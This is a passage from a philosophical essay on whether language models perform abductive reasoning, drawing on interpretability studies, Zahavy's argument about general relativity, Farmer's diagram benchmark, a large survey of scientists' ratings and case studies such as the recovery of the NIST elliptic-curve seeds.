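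The term "over-abduction" has been coined for a model's tendency to explain when no explanation is justified. Where a person might say that more information is needed, a model often guesses because its task is to produce a plausible continuation.

Floridi and colleagues answer five objections.

| Objection | Their reply |
|---|---|
| Models do not infer anything, so comparing them with human abduction is misguided. | The comparison is an analogy, but the resemblance is systematic because models learn from human explanations. |
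| Models sometimes outperform people on reasoning tests. | They may have met many similar problems in training, and they can fail when the format changes. |
| Abduction requires common sense and a knowledge of causes, which models lack. | Text records so many causal relations that associations between words are often enough to imitate causal reasoning. |
| Models' explanations are often incoherent or irrelevant. | Larger and better-trained models are more coherent, so the resemblance is more than a coincidence. |
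| The analysis covers only models that complete text token by token. | It concerns current technology, and even GPT-5.1, which writes hidden reasoning before it answers, works that way. |

In their reply to the first objection, Floridi and colleagues concede that choosing the next word is a purely statistical inference, so they deny only that it is abductive.

Their second reply relies partly on models' mistakes, citing a 2024 finding that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often accepted fallacious arguments. Those models are several generations old, but even a current model's mistakes would not settle whether it makes inferences. As Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) point out in *How LLMs Might Think*, an incorrect inference is still an inference. A mathematics teacher who finds such an error in a student's work concludes that the student was reasoning, though badly.

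Failures after small changes of format are better evidence. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) compare a model that fails in this way to a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor would reasonably suspect that the student had memorised the answers. But each failure needs its own explanation. Models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", for instance, because they receive the word as a few tokens rather than separate letters. Grzankowski and colleagues regard this as closer to a limit of perception than of reasoning.

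### Does token prediction rule out inference?

Language models do, broadly, produce text by predicting tokens, but this does not settle whether they infer. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner describe the Redescription Fallacy, which is to argue that a system cannot have some mental capacity merely because its workings can be described more simply. The same reasoning would imply that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, or that a brain cannot infer because it is a collection of firing neurons. To rule out inference, a critic would have to show that a system that predicts tokens cannot also carry out the processes that inference requires. Pointing out the fallacy does not show that models do infer, because that depends on what happens inside them.

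The answer also depends on what "inference" means. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) counts every prediction by a language model as an inductive inference, because the model generalises from its training text. *Language and Thought* (2025) counts only some of them. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) accepts "inference" as a statistical term but rejects "reasoning" because of its psychological connotations. All three positions are compatible with what Floridi and colleagues say about the mechanism. They deny a stronger claim, that the model moves from an observation to a hypothesis because the observation supports the hypothesis.

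Philosophers disagree about what that stronger kind of inference involves. Gottlieb and colleagues compare three theories. Paul Boghossian holds that a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum require only that a rule built into the mind lead from one thought to the next because of the thoughts' structure, whether or not the thinker is aware of it. Cameron Buckner requires even less. Some lions have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed cannot kick them. On Buckner's theory, a lioness makes an inference when she recognises that a new giraffe is in the same situation and attacks. By that standard, a model that classifies the cold car with other cases of weak batteries may well be making an inference too. It is unclear what evidence would show that the model meets Boghossian's standard.

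Gottlieb and colleagues ask what it takes to change a transition from one thought to another, without choosing among these theories. Suppose someone eats lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and vomits. The smell may then make them feel sick even after they learn that the fish was poisoned. An inference responds to reasons, but an association like this one weakens only through extinction, which means meeting the smell repeatedly without being sick, or through counterconditioning, which pairs the smell with something pleasant.

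They apply this test to the ways of changing a model's behaviour. Further training on text looks like extinction, because a model that has learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously" will stop doing so after enough training on text where other words follow "sleep". Training on human ratings looks like counterconditioning, because low scores discourage a response. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, affects the whole model and so provides no evidence about a particular transition.

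Gottlieb and colleagues argue that a language model does not respond to reasons during a conversation, even when it seems to. For example, if a user tells a model that Baltimore is not in Texas, the model may stop calling Baltimore the capital of Texas. But to act for a reason, they say, a thinker must believe it. A model's beliefs, if it has any, are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and these stay fixed during a conversation. They conclude that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association.

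This conclusion would apply to a hypothesis loop. When the model reads that ammonia has darkened the white solid and drops silver as a hypothesis, its weights stay the same. But the argument assumes that a reason has to be a standing belief, and Gottlieb and colleagues also count passing judgements as thoughts. A chemist who sees the solid darken and rules out silver is responding to a reason, whether or not the observation reaches long-term memory. The model's temporary activity might play the same role even though its weights are fixed. Gottlieb and colleagues also grant that learning from examples within a prompt does not look much like association, so their argument is least convincing for the kind of change that a hypothesis loop relies on.

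### What models learn from explanations

The second premise leaves out part of how developers now train models. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model works through a problem in mathematics or programming, a separate program checks the answer or the steps, and training reinforces what passes. An argument that sounds good but reaches a wrong answer receives no reward. Floridi and colleagues overlook this change when they write that successive GPT models have added nothing extraordinary apart from scale and broader training data.

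Kempt and Lavie conclude that imitating step-by-step reasoning can be a form of reasoning, since it solves problems and produces new information. They add that abductive reasoning seems to come easily to models, although they agree with the sceptics that models lack human understanding. Their conclusion depends on defining reasoning by what it achieves, and a sceptic can reject that definition. Rewarding a model for correct mathematics also does not show that it can judge hypotheses about an unknown solution, where no program holds the answer.

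The origin of an ability does not determine what the ability is. An apprentice mechanic may learn about cold batteries entirely from a manual and then use that knowledge to diagnose a car. Grzankowski and colleagues use the term "etiological strategy" for the attempt to explain away a model's apparent mental abilities by their causal history, and find that it does not settle whether the model has those abilities.

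### Whether the argument proves too much

The third premise is true of a model that answers from its prompt alone. But for Peirce, checking a hypothesis belongs to induction, so a reasoner that never checks anything could still perform abduction. Floridi and colleagues come close to saying this. Using the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between discovering a hypothesis and justifying it, they write that models "seem to perform only the first part", which is abduction in Peirce's sense.

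The premise has more force against inference to the best explanation, because accepting an explanation requires some justification. But the textbook rule only requires comparing the candidates against the evidence already available. A person who concluded from the spilt coffee alone that Bob had slipped would also be making an inference, though a weak one.

Without the third premise, the argument relies more on sampling and association, which may disqualify people as well. *Where do hypotheses come from?* (Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman, 2016) starts from the finding that people reason fairly well about hypotheses they are given but make systematic errors when they have to think of their own. It proposes that the mind draws hypotheses at random, with the more probable ones more likely to come up. An unlimited number of draws would reproduce the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives, but people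 have little time and make only a few, which leads to familiar biases such as staying too close to an initial guess. The model reproduced several known biases, and two experiments confirmed its prediction that spelling out different examples of a hypothesis could push people's probability judgements in opposite directions.

This model of people's judgements does not establish how the brain produces them. But if it is even roughly right, random sampling does not distinguish a language model from a human reasoner. Kapitan's view that generating hypotheses is not inferential leads to the same conclusion, because on that view a language model could not fail at abduction by generating hypotheses without inference.

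Floridi and colleagues could reply that people sample hypotheses about the world, whereas a model samples words, and that people then evaluate the hypotheses. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model's words reflect hypotheses that it represents internally. Evaluation comes after sampling, and in a hypothesis loop the model shares it with other components.

### Hypotheses inside the model

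The most direct evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), in which Anthropic researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in 2024. They built a more interpretable approximation of the model out of "features", units of internal activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how these features influenced one another. They then suppressed selected features in the original model to see whether its answer changed, because a feature can accompany an answer without helping to cause it.

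In one test, researchers described to a language model a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked which one other symptom to ask her about, and the model answered "visual disturbances". The model's features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active, although the prompt did not contain the word. Features for gallbladder and bile-duct disorders, a rival diagnosis, were also active. The pre-eclampsia features activated others that represented further symptoms of the condition, including vision problems. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of the rival diagnosis.

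This sequence closely resembles abduction followed by the choice of a test. The symptoms activated an explanation that nobody had supplied, and that explanation influenced which question the model asked next. In this case at least, the model was doing more than reproducing the surface form of an explanation, because it had not yet written one.

One case does not show how common such processes are. Lindsey and colleagues chose a textbook example and say that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Another prompt described a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model suggested asking about chest pain, which is a good way to distinguish two possible heart conditions, but the researchers could not tell whether it had compared how likely chest pain was under each. The pre-eclampsia test also involved a well-known diagnosis,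 and it included no reply from the patient, so it did not show the model revising a hypothesis.

The same work bears on over-abduction. When asked to continue a sentence about the sport of Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the model wrote that he played pickleball. When asked the question as a chat assistant, it replied that it could not find a definitive record of him. In the assistant setting, features that promote a "can't answer" response are active by default, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. When the researchers activated the familiarity features, the model named a sport. Training can therefore teach a token predictor to withhold a guess, though imperfectly. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write, apparently because his name was familiar. These tests concerned facts about people, so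 they do not show how readily a model withholds an explanation for a puzzling observation.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) examines models designed to carry out intermediate steps internally rather than in words. Some patterns that earlier researchers had taken as signs of this reasoning also appeared in comparison models without the relevant mechanism, and even in untrained models. An internal pattern that looks like a hypothesis is therefore weak evidence that the model is using one, until someone changes the pattern and observes the effect.

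*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) describes its evidence about models' internal beliefs as correlational. It also finds that a belief does not reliably lead to a useful test. Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the shortfall in final choices by 10.9 percentage points but reduced the shortfall in choosing what to sample by only 3.0 points.

If hypotheses do form internally, the written trace may not show when or how. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) sets out how to decide whether reasoning takes place mainly in a model's hidden states or in the text it writes. If it takes place in the text, editing the text should have the greatest effect on the answer. If it takes place in the hidden states, the model's answer should often be fixed before it writes anything, and changing those states should change the answer even when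 the written reasoning is incomplete or misleading. The pre-eclampsia test fits the hidden-state prediction.

Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on an agent partway through a hypothesis loop, suppressing its current hypothesis to see whether its next test changes. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to February 2026, lists the internal mechanisms that distinguish abduction from other kinds of inference as a subject for future work.

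### The model or the whole system

Floridi and colleagues write that models do not validate their hypotheses against reality unless other systems augment them, "which only proves the point". In a hypothesis loop, an outside check augments the model in this way, so the strength of their remark depends on whether the right thing to assess is the model alone or the whole loop.

The best case for assessing the model alone begins with an analogy that Floridi and colleagues draw with arithmetic. Developers have given models calculators because the models were unreliable at complex calculations, and a correct answer from the calculator does not show that the model can multiply. A scaffold can similarly supply good scientific practice. If it requires several hypotheses and a written prediction, and rejects a verdict that lacks evidence, much of the credit belongs to its designers. *When Agents Fail*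 (2026) makes a similar point about benchmarks: a scaffold that extensively supports a particular task may be doing part of the task. Someone who moved the model to a plainer scaffold would lose that part. Moreover, the apparatus does not propose explanations. It can show that ammonia darkens the solid, but something else has to suggest mercury(I) as the explanation.

The best argument for assessing the system rather than the bare model is that scientists also depend on tools and written records. Penzias and Wilson needed an antenna to test their explanations of the unexpected signal, and nobody concludes from this that they could not reason. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can serve the same function as biological memory if its owner consults it reliably, and that it should then count as part of the owner's cognitive process. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)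 takes up this idea, noting that the larger system may have a capacity that the bare model lacks. An agent's trace resembles such a notebook because the scaffold puts it in front of the model at every step. If the trace counts as memory, the agent can acquire a belief without any change in the model's weights, which removes the main obstacle that Gottlieb and colleagues found to treating its revisions as rational.

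Engineers have practical reasons to treat the system as a unit. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) defines it as the model, the scaffold, the environment and the user who delegates the task, because changing the available commands or the form of the feedback can change the results even if the weights stay the same. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that agents become reliable largely by moving memory and skills out of the model and into lasting external structures.

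The claim that augmentation "only proves the point" also makes the sceptical view hard to test, because the view is treated as confirmed whether a model fails to check its hypotheses on its own or checks them well with tools. This is reasonable if the view is only about unaided models, which a hypothesis loop does not test. But it cannot support the broader claim that an agent built around such a model does not perform abduction.

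Assessing the system also has a drawback, because its boundary can be drawn too widely. Floridi and colleagues recommend using a model as an "abduction generator" whose suggestions a person then evaluates. The person and the model carry out an inquiry together, but it would be odd to credit the model with the person's judgement. Saying that a system performs abduction therefore explains little without specifying what each part contributed.

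The two senses of abduction suggest assessing different systems. For generative abduction, the system to assess is the model together with the trace it reads, because the candidate hypotheses come from there unless the prompt supplied them. For accepting and revising hypotheses, it is the whole loop, because ruling out silver takes an apparatus that produces the result, a scaffold that returns it and a model that interprets it correctly.

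Researchers can estimate these contributions by running one model in several scaffolds and several models in one scaffold. *When Agents Fail* treats these comparisons as a useful addition to overall scores but notes that an interface that suits one model may be difficult for another. A scaffold's measured contribution may therefore differ from model to model.

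## Whether language models can propose new kinds of explanation

Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for pre-eclampsia when the prompt did not name it, but obstetrics textbooks cover the condition. A sceptic could accept that models make such inferences and still doubt that a model could propose a kind of explanation nobody had written down.

### Known causes and new ones

An agent that picks one metal from a list of three it was given has not proposed anything. An agent without a list does more when it recalls a familiar kind of cause that fits the new case. Adams and Le Verrier did this with Neptune, since astronomers already knew about planets and needed only to suppose one more. Einstein proposed a new kind of cause when he attributed the irregularity in Mercury's orbit to the curvature of space and time, which no astronomer of Le Verrier's day would have listed as a possible cause.

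Nobody supplied the hypothesis for either Neptune or general relativity, so both can count as generative abduction. They differ in degree rather than kind, because new concepts are usually built from older ones. Mathematicians had studied curved spaces for decades before Einstein used them to describe gravity.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind argues that language models cannot do what Einstein did, which was to propose a cause that no one had yet described. The machine-learning conference ICML accepted the essay as a position paper, a format for arguments rather than experiments. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy concedes that models can choose the most plausible of several known causes, as a doctor matches symptoms to a disease.

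### Zahavy's argument from general relativity

The title of Zahavy's paper comes from a letter in which Einstein described discovery as a cycle. A scientist jumps from experience to axioms, the basic assumptions of a theory, then deduces consequences and compares them with experience. Zahavy argues from four premises that language models cannot make the jump.

1. Data did not force general relativity on anyone. Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate, and astronomers blamed its one known failure, Mercury's orbit, on the unseen planet Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce.
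2. Nobody can deduce a theory's axioms, because deduction starts from them. Zahavy thinks a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions.
3. Einstein reached his assumptions by imagining physical experiences. He pictured someone falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity, and a physicist in a box accelerating through empty space, who would see released objects drop to the floor as they do on Earth. He concluded that acceleration and gravity are equivalent.
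4. Language models have no physical experience. They manipulate the words of physics without contact with the things the words describe.

Zahavy concludes that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump. He proposes world models as a remedy. These are programs that simulate an environment where an agent can act, so the agent could cut the lift cable and watch what happens.

### Testing the premises

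The claim about data is right about prediction errors, but a theory can predict a fact without explaining it. Newton's theory uses two kinds of mass, one that measures how strongly gravity pulls on a body and one that measures how hard the body is to accelerate. Experiments had shown them to be equal to within about one part in a billion, which is why all bodies fall at the same rate. Newton's theory accommodates this equality but does not explain it. Einstein called the law "uncommonly peculiar", so he did have a puzzling observation to explain. Data also helped him later. By Zahavy's own account, Einstein knew by the summer of 1915 that an earlier version of his theory gave the wrong orbit for Mercury, and this was one of his reasons for abandoning it.

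A language model in a hypothesis loop can also start without a prediction error, because its training is over and researchers can prompt it to look for unexplained coincidences or conflicting theories. Zahavy grants that a model might notice that the constant speed of light in Maxwell's equations conflicts with Newton's absolute time, but adds that finding a conflict is different from finding the principle that resolves it. That distinction is fair, but the lack of an error signal no longer explains why a model would fail.

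Zahavy also suspects that a system built to compress data would have preserved Newton's theory by positing a planet like Vulcan. That may be so, but Le Verrier, a leading astronomer of the time, did the same. His abduction was good even though the hypothesis was false, so a system that proposed Vulcan would be reasoning as well as he did.

Nobody can deduce axioms, but this counts against language models only if they are limited to induction and deduction. Zahavy infers that limit largely from how they learn. This inference has the same weakness as the argument that a token predictor cannot reason, because a system trained by generalising from text can produce sentences that are not generalisations from anything. A model asked for ten principles that would reconcile Newton with Maxwell will write ten without having deduced them. They may all be bad, but someone has to read them to find out.

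The account of Einstein's imagination relies on his own recollections, including a remark that words seemed to play no part in his thinking. Even if the remark is accurate, his thinking could have been visual or mathematical rather than bodily. He had never fallen from a roof or ridden in an accelerating box in empty space, so he had to work out what an observer there would find. Part of the answer follows from a law he could have read in a book, that all bodies fall at the same rate. Anything a falling person lets go of therefore stays alongside them, as if it had no weight. The bolder step was to extend the equivalence of gravity and acceleration from falling bodies to all of physics, including light and clocks. Physical sensation is little help with that step, since nobody can feel gravity bend light.

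A model that handles only text has no experience of its own, but an agent can run simulations. An ordinary simulator based on Newton's laws would show released objects falling the same way in an accelerating box and in a box at rest on Earth, so an agent could already make the observation in Einstein's thought experiment. It is unknown whether the agent would see a new principle in the result.

The argument's largest step is from one discovery to scientific invention in general. Even if Einstein needed imagined sensation, this shows only that it is one way to reach a new theory. Zahavy mentions others. He traces Kepler's work to a Neoplatonic belief in the centrality of the Sun, and he limits the proposal about world models to the physical sciences, allowing that mathematicians may draw on abstract structures instead. General relativity is also an extreme standard, since most scientists form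 hypotheses without ever proposing anything comparable.

It is still reasonable to doubt whether language models would introduce a concept as new as Einstein's. Asking today's models about gravity cannot settle this, because their training data includes his work. A fairer test would use a model trained only on text from before 1907, when he began to extend relativity to gravity.

### Farmer's reply: diagrams in place of a body

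Michael Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, answers Zahavy by proposing that a good representation can substitute for physical experience. Redrawing a problem can reveal a relation that was hard to find before, which Farmer calls representational grounding. The new representation grounds an inference if it keeps the structure that the inference depends on and makes the inference possible, or much easier to compute, when it wasn't with the original. For example, a contour map lets a walker see at a glance where a hill is steep, which would be tedious to work out from a table of heights.

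Farmer adds that different sciences often draw the same mathematics in the same way without having agreed to. For example, several fields study quantities that look unchanged after a half turn, and they all draw them as short lines without an arrowhead, because an arrowhead would point the other way after the turn. A model that recognises the drawing could connect two fields that share no useful technical terms. Farmer predicts that this will fail for decorative pictures, which are not constrained in this way, and for symbols whose meaning varies, since an arrow can stand for a force in one diagram and a cause in another.

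Farmer argues against the thesis that scientific abduction requires a reasoner in continuous bodily contact with the world. Zahavy may mean only that a reasoner must be able to simulate physical situations. Einstein was not in contact with a falling lift when he imagined one, and the proposed remedy is a simulation rather than a body. If Zahavy means only the weaker claim, refuting the stronger thesis does not refute the argument.

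Farmer defends a claim about what he calls identity abduction, which is hypothesizing that two seemingly distinct structures are the same object. An episode has to meet four conditions to count as identity abduction.

1. The prompt and its context did not supply the correspondence.
2. The reasoner states which named object in one structure matches which in the other, rather than remarking on a resemblance.
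3. The correspondence has at least one consequence that others can verify independently.
4. The reasoner proposes the correspondence before checking it.

Farmer's criteria do not require a surprising observation or a hypothesis that explains one, so an episode could meet them without being abduction in Peirce's sense. It would be abduction if the surprising observation were the resemblance between two fields' diagrams, since that resemblance would be expected if both diagrams showed the same object.

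Farmer's example is a session on 10 July 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Farmer showed it a figure summarising a mathematical model of gravitational-wave memory, the lasting distortion that a passing gravitational wave leaves behind. Without naming any other field, Farmer asked it to search the web for similar-looking images and examine their sources for possible improvements. Claude remarked that one panel was drawn like maps used in cosmology. It then proposed that the mathematics at the centre of the figure was equivalent to the Kaiser–Squires method, which astronomers use to infer the distribution of mass from slight distortions in the images of distant galaxies.

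The proposal can be checked with a little algebra. Physicists divide a pattern on a sphere into parts numbered ℓ = 0, 1, 2 and so on, from coarse to fine. An operator written Δ multiplies part ℓ by −ℓ(ℓ+1). The gravitational-wave model uses Δ(Δ+2), which therefore multiplies part ℓ by

ℓ(ℓ+1) × [ℓ(ℓ+1) − 2] = (ℓ−1)ℓ(ℓ+1)(ℓ+2).

The structure behind the mass maps gives the same polynomial, apart from a constant factor of one half. Both expressions are zero when ℓ is 0 or 1, so both methods lose the same two parts of the pattern. In a numerical trial, the mass-mapping method recovered all the remaining parts of an artificial gravitational-wave source to within rounding error.

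The algebra supports the equivalence but doesn't show how the model came to propose it. Farmer lists several reasons for caution. The session belonged to a longer research programme with the same model, so earlier material might have influenced it. The model may have relied on the figure's equations and labels rather than on the drawing. A person supplied the strategy of looking for similar images. The first checks took place in the same workflow as the proposal. Farmer also doesn't claim that the equivalence is new to science. The first condition excludes only help from the prompt and its context, so an episode could meet it even if the model had seen the connection in its training text.

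One well-documented episode could refute the claim that no language model can make such a connection, provided that critics accept the episode as abduction. But Farmer picked this session because it worked, and nobody can estimate how often models succeed without a count of similar sessions that produced nothing or a false match.

The proposed remedy is the Diagram Abduction Benchmark (DAB-30), a set of thirty scientific figures. Some have a known counterpart in another field, some are decoys that look similar but differ in a crucial respect, and for the rest nobody knows whether a counterpart exists. Each run starts in a fresh session. Other versions of the test remove the figure's text or provide only the equations, to find out what the model relies on. The scoring penalizes false discoveries more than missed ones, and a system may decline to propose anything. Farmer's paper of August 2026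 reports no results from the benchmark and leaves running it to a second paper.

### What scientists thought of models' hypotheses

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, sought evidence from more than one session by turning to the researchers who wrote 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. A model extracted each paper's puzzle, background facts and hypotheses. A filter then discarded any puzzle or background that came too close to giving the hypotheses away. This is a practical way to enforce the condition that nobody supplies the hypothesis.

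Twenty-six language models proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. Seven were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and nineteen were ordinary chat models. Each author received five hypotheses about their own paper and rated each one's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, as well as their own willingness to pursue it. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable answers, yielding 25,139 sets of ratings.

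Bao and colleagues report three patterns. The first is that models very rarely proposed that an expected effect is absent. Human authors also did this rarely, in 0.8 per cent of papers, but every model did it much less often. In 90.6 per cent of the cases where the authors had proposed an absence, no model did. The gap remained when models had access to web search. The authors may have had an advantage, because they could draw on preliminary results that the models never saw.

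Reasoning models did produce more varied hypotheses than chat models. Bao and colleagues converted each hypothesis into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how widely the hypotheses spread out from the puzzle. The chat models' hypotheses clustered together, while the reasoning models' hypotheses were about as diverse as those of the human authors, with no significant difference between them. Variety matters for the candidate set because several models that all propose silver are no better than one. But a wide spread is not evidence of new concepts, because the measure cannot distinguish a new mechanism from a familiar one applied to a different molecule.

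A hypothesis's probability of being true affected the scientists' willingness to pursue it more than twice as much as its novelty or feasibility did. They also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, which they rated as more probable and less novel. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the models' hypotheses, however they had rated them. All the scientists knew that the hypotheses came from AI, so the study cannot separate reluctance about an idea from reluctance about its source. Ratings were lowest in the social sciences, though the differences were small.

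These preferences make expert approval a poor test for new kinds of explanation. Unfamiliar ideas tend to look improbable at first, so a panel that favours the probable and familiar would mark them down whether a person or a machine proposed them. Most geologists in 1920, for example, would have given continental drift a low score.

Automated judges agree only weakly with the experts. When models rated the hypotheses on the same scale of 1 to 9, the correlation with scientists' ratings never exceeded 0.35. The models placed almost everything in the upper middle of the scale. They also rated models' hypotheses as more novel than the authors'. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, gave average novelty scores of 6.67 to the models' hypotheses and 4.36 to the authors'. Bao and colleagues did better by training a small model on the scientists' ratings. In biology, it picked the hypothesis that the scientist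 considered more novel in 69 per cent of pairs. For comparison, reviewers of conference papers agreed with each other about 61 per cent of the time.

The study provides little evidence about Zahavy's claim. Each puzzle came from a finished paper, so a person had already noticed what needed explaining, and nobody checked whether a hypothesis introduced a new concept. Each model also had a single attempt and no experiment to learn from. The results show what general-purpose models suggest first, which is only the start of a hypothesis loop.

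### Novelty as a criterion

*Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) also found that models judge novelty poorly. It tested them on 1,381 research ideas that experts had assessed. The models' written reasons closely resembled the experts', but their verdicts often differed, which suggests that a model can learn how reviewers discuss novelty without learning to recognise it.

This is a practical problem because research agents use judgements of novelty to decide which hypotheses to keep. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) compares how they make these judgements. In VirSci, agents vote on which idea is the most novel. AI Co-Scientist discards hypotheses it judges not to be novel in a quick first review, based on what the model remembers from training. It consults the web, or papers that a scientist provides, only in a later, fuller review. If the model misremembers during the first review, it could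 therefore discard a new idea before searching for earlier work.

Whether a model performed an abduction depends on where it got the hypothesis, not on whether the hypothesis is new. An abduced hypothesis need not be new to the world, as with Peirce's governor, and a model may report a new hypothesis that a person put in the prompt. Novelty still helps to establish where the hypothesis came from, because a model cannot copy an answer that nobody has written down.

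### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

A puzzle that a model solved in October 2026 comes close to this ideal. ECDSA is a widely used method for signing digital messages, and its security depends on elliptic curves. The US standards agency NIST published a set of recommended curves in 2000. Each came with a seed, a 160-bit number from which a fixed procedure derives part of the curve. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. Some people suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until one produced a curve with a secret weakness.

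The most popular innocent explanation was that Jerry Solinas, who worked at the agency, had typed a joke about deserving a pay rise and run it through a hash function, which turns any text into a scrambled number. Nobody could find the sentence, and in 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a reward for it.

An Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the joke, according to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*. The model solved it in under half an hour. Human Coders News' *Claude retrouve l'origine des seeds des courbes NIST utilisées par ECDSA* (2026) summarises the method. The model noticed a telltale pattern in the leading bits of the seeds, which pointed to a standard random number generator from the drand48 family. This generator computes each internal state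 X from the one before by the rule

Xₙ₊₁ = (aXₙ + c) mod 2⁴⁸,

where a and c are fixed numbers. The seeds reveal only part of each state, but the model recovered the rest with a technique called lattice reduction. Anyone who knows one state can run the rule backwards to the start. The starting value turned out to be the time on the computer's clock, in seconds since the beginning of 1970.

Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this by writing a separate program. It starts the generator at a given second, takes 20 bytes at a time as a possible seed and rejects any seed that gives an unsuitable curve. When the program starts from 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd candidate is the published seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves.

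The matches cannot plausibly be a coincidence. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds. Even if each second could yield 7,000 candidates, roughly the most that any published curve needed, the hypothesis allows fewer than 2³⁹ of the 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds. The probability of matching a given seed by luck is therefore below 2⁻¹²¹, and the program reproduces several. The result is also strong evidence against a secret weakness. Valsorda estimates that someone choosing freely among clock times and early candidates would have had about 30 bits of choice, far fewer than the 70 bits in the most serious proposal for how the agency might have rigged a curve.

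The table sets the episode against the five conditions for generative abduction.

| Condition | Does the episode meet it? |
|---|---|
| The observation was unexpected | Probably. Hashes of a sentence would show no such pattern. |
| The hypothesis would make the observation expected | Yes. The generator reproduces the published seeds exactly. |
| Nobody supplied the hypothesis | Apparently. The known theory was a different one, and the employee left it out. |
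| The agent held the hypothesis as worth testing | Apparently. The model went on to recover the generator's state, which would have failed for the wrong generator. |
| Later evidence can displace the hypothesis | Yes. Valsorda's program could have produced different seeds. |

It is uncertain whether the pattern surprised the model because we don't know whether the model noticed the pattern or thought of the generator first. It may have noticed an odd pattern and then thought of a generator that would explain it, which is how Peirce describes abduction. Or it may have gone through the common generators one by one, looking for the mark each would leave. In that case, the pattern would have been a successful test rather than a surprise, and the procedure would be closer to DENDRAL's, though with a list the model drew up itself. Both procedures lead to the same answer, so only the trace could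 show which one the model used.

The employee may also have made the problem easier by leaving out the joke, a false lead, though this did not supply the answer. People who knew the story spent their time guessing sentences, and a model that had heard it might have done the same.

The procedure yields roughly twice as many valid seeds as the published standards contain, and nobody knows why the rest were skipped. The successful hypothesis has thus produced a new surprising fact, in Peirce's terms. Valsorda suggests that the original program may have used the same generator for another purpose along the way, or contained a bug, but neither idea has been confirmed.

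On the available evidence, this is a good example of generative abduction by a language model. It contradicts Zahavy's broader statement that generative AI lacks a mechanism for abduction, but not the claim about new concepts. Programmers have long used the clock to seed random number generators, so the model applied a familiar cause to an unsolved case, as Adams and Le Verrier did with Neptune. The puzzle also consisted entirely of numbers and required no knowledge of the physical world that a text-trained model might lack.

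### A disputed enzyme system

The origin of a hypothesis is much harder to establish in a case from the month before. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists first noticed as a repeating pattern in DNA and later turned into a tool for editing genes. About 950 Claude agents took part in the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). In viruses that infect bacteria, they found a family of enzymes associated with a similar array of repeats. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that one agent spotted the repeats by eye.

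As that title indicates, nobody yet knows what the system does. The agents proposed that the enzymes and the repeats belong together, which is a modest hypothesis, but they mainly found something that needs explaining. In Peirce's schema, this finding is the surprising fact in the first line, and it still lacks a hypothesis that would make it a matter of course.

Anthropic wrote that Claude "autonomously discovered" the system, but Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a researcher from the University of Copenhagen, soon disputed that the find was original. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mestre's team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the announced finding matched the team's work. According to Bot Mutiny, the team had studied the enzymes for four years.

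If the Copenhagen team found the enzymes first, the discovery was not new, but the agents could still have made it independently. Two groups searching similar DNA databases for unusual patterns may well find the same one, just as Adams and Le Verrier both predicted Neptune's position. If Anthropic's scientists steered the agents towards these enzymes, however, the agents deserve less credit, even if nobody had seen the repeats before. A search of published papers could not have settled either point, because the Copenhagen work was unpublished. The scientists' instructions and the agents' traces would be better evidence, because they would show who first singled out this family of enzymes and what the agents knew when they examined it.

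## How proposed hypotheses are scored

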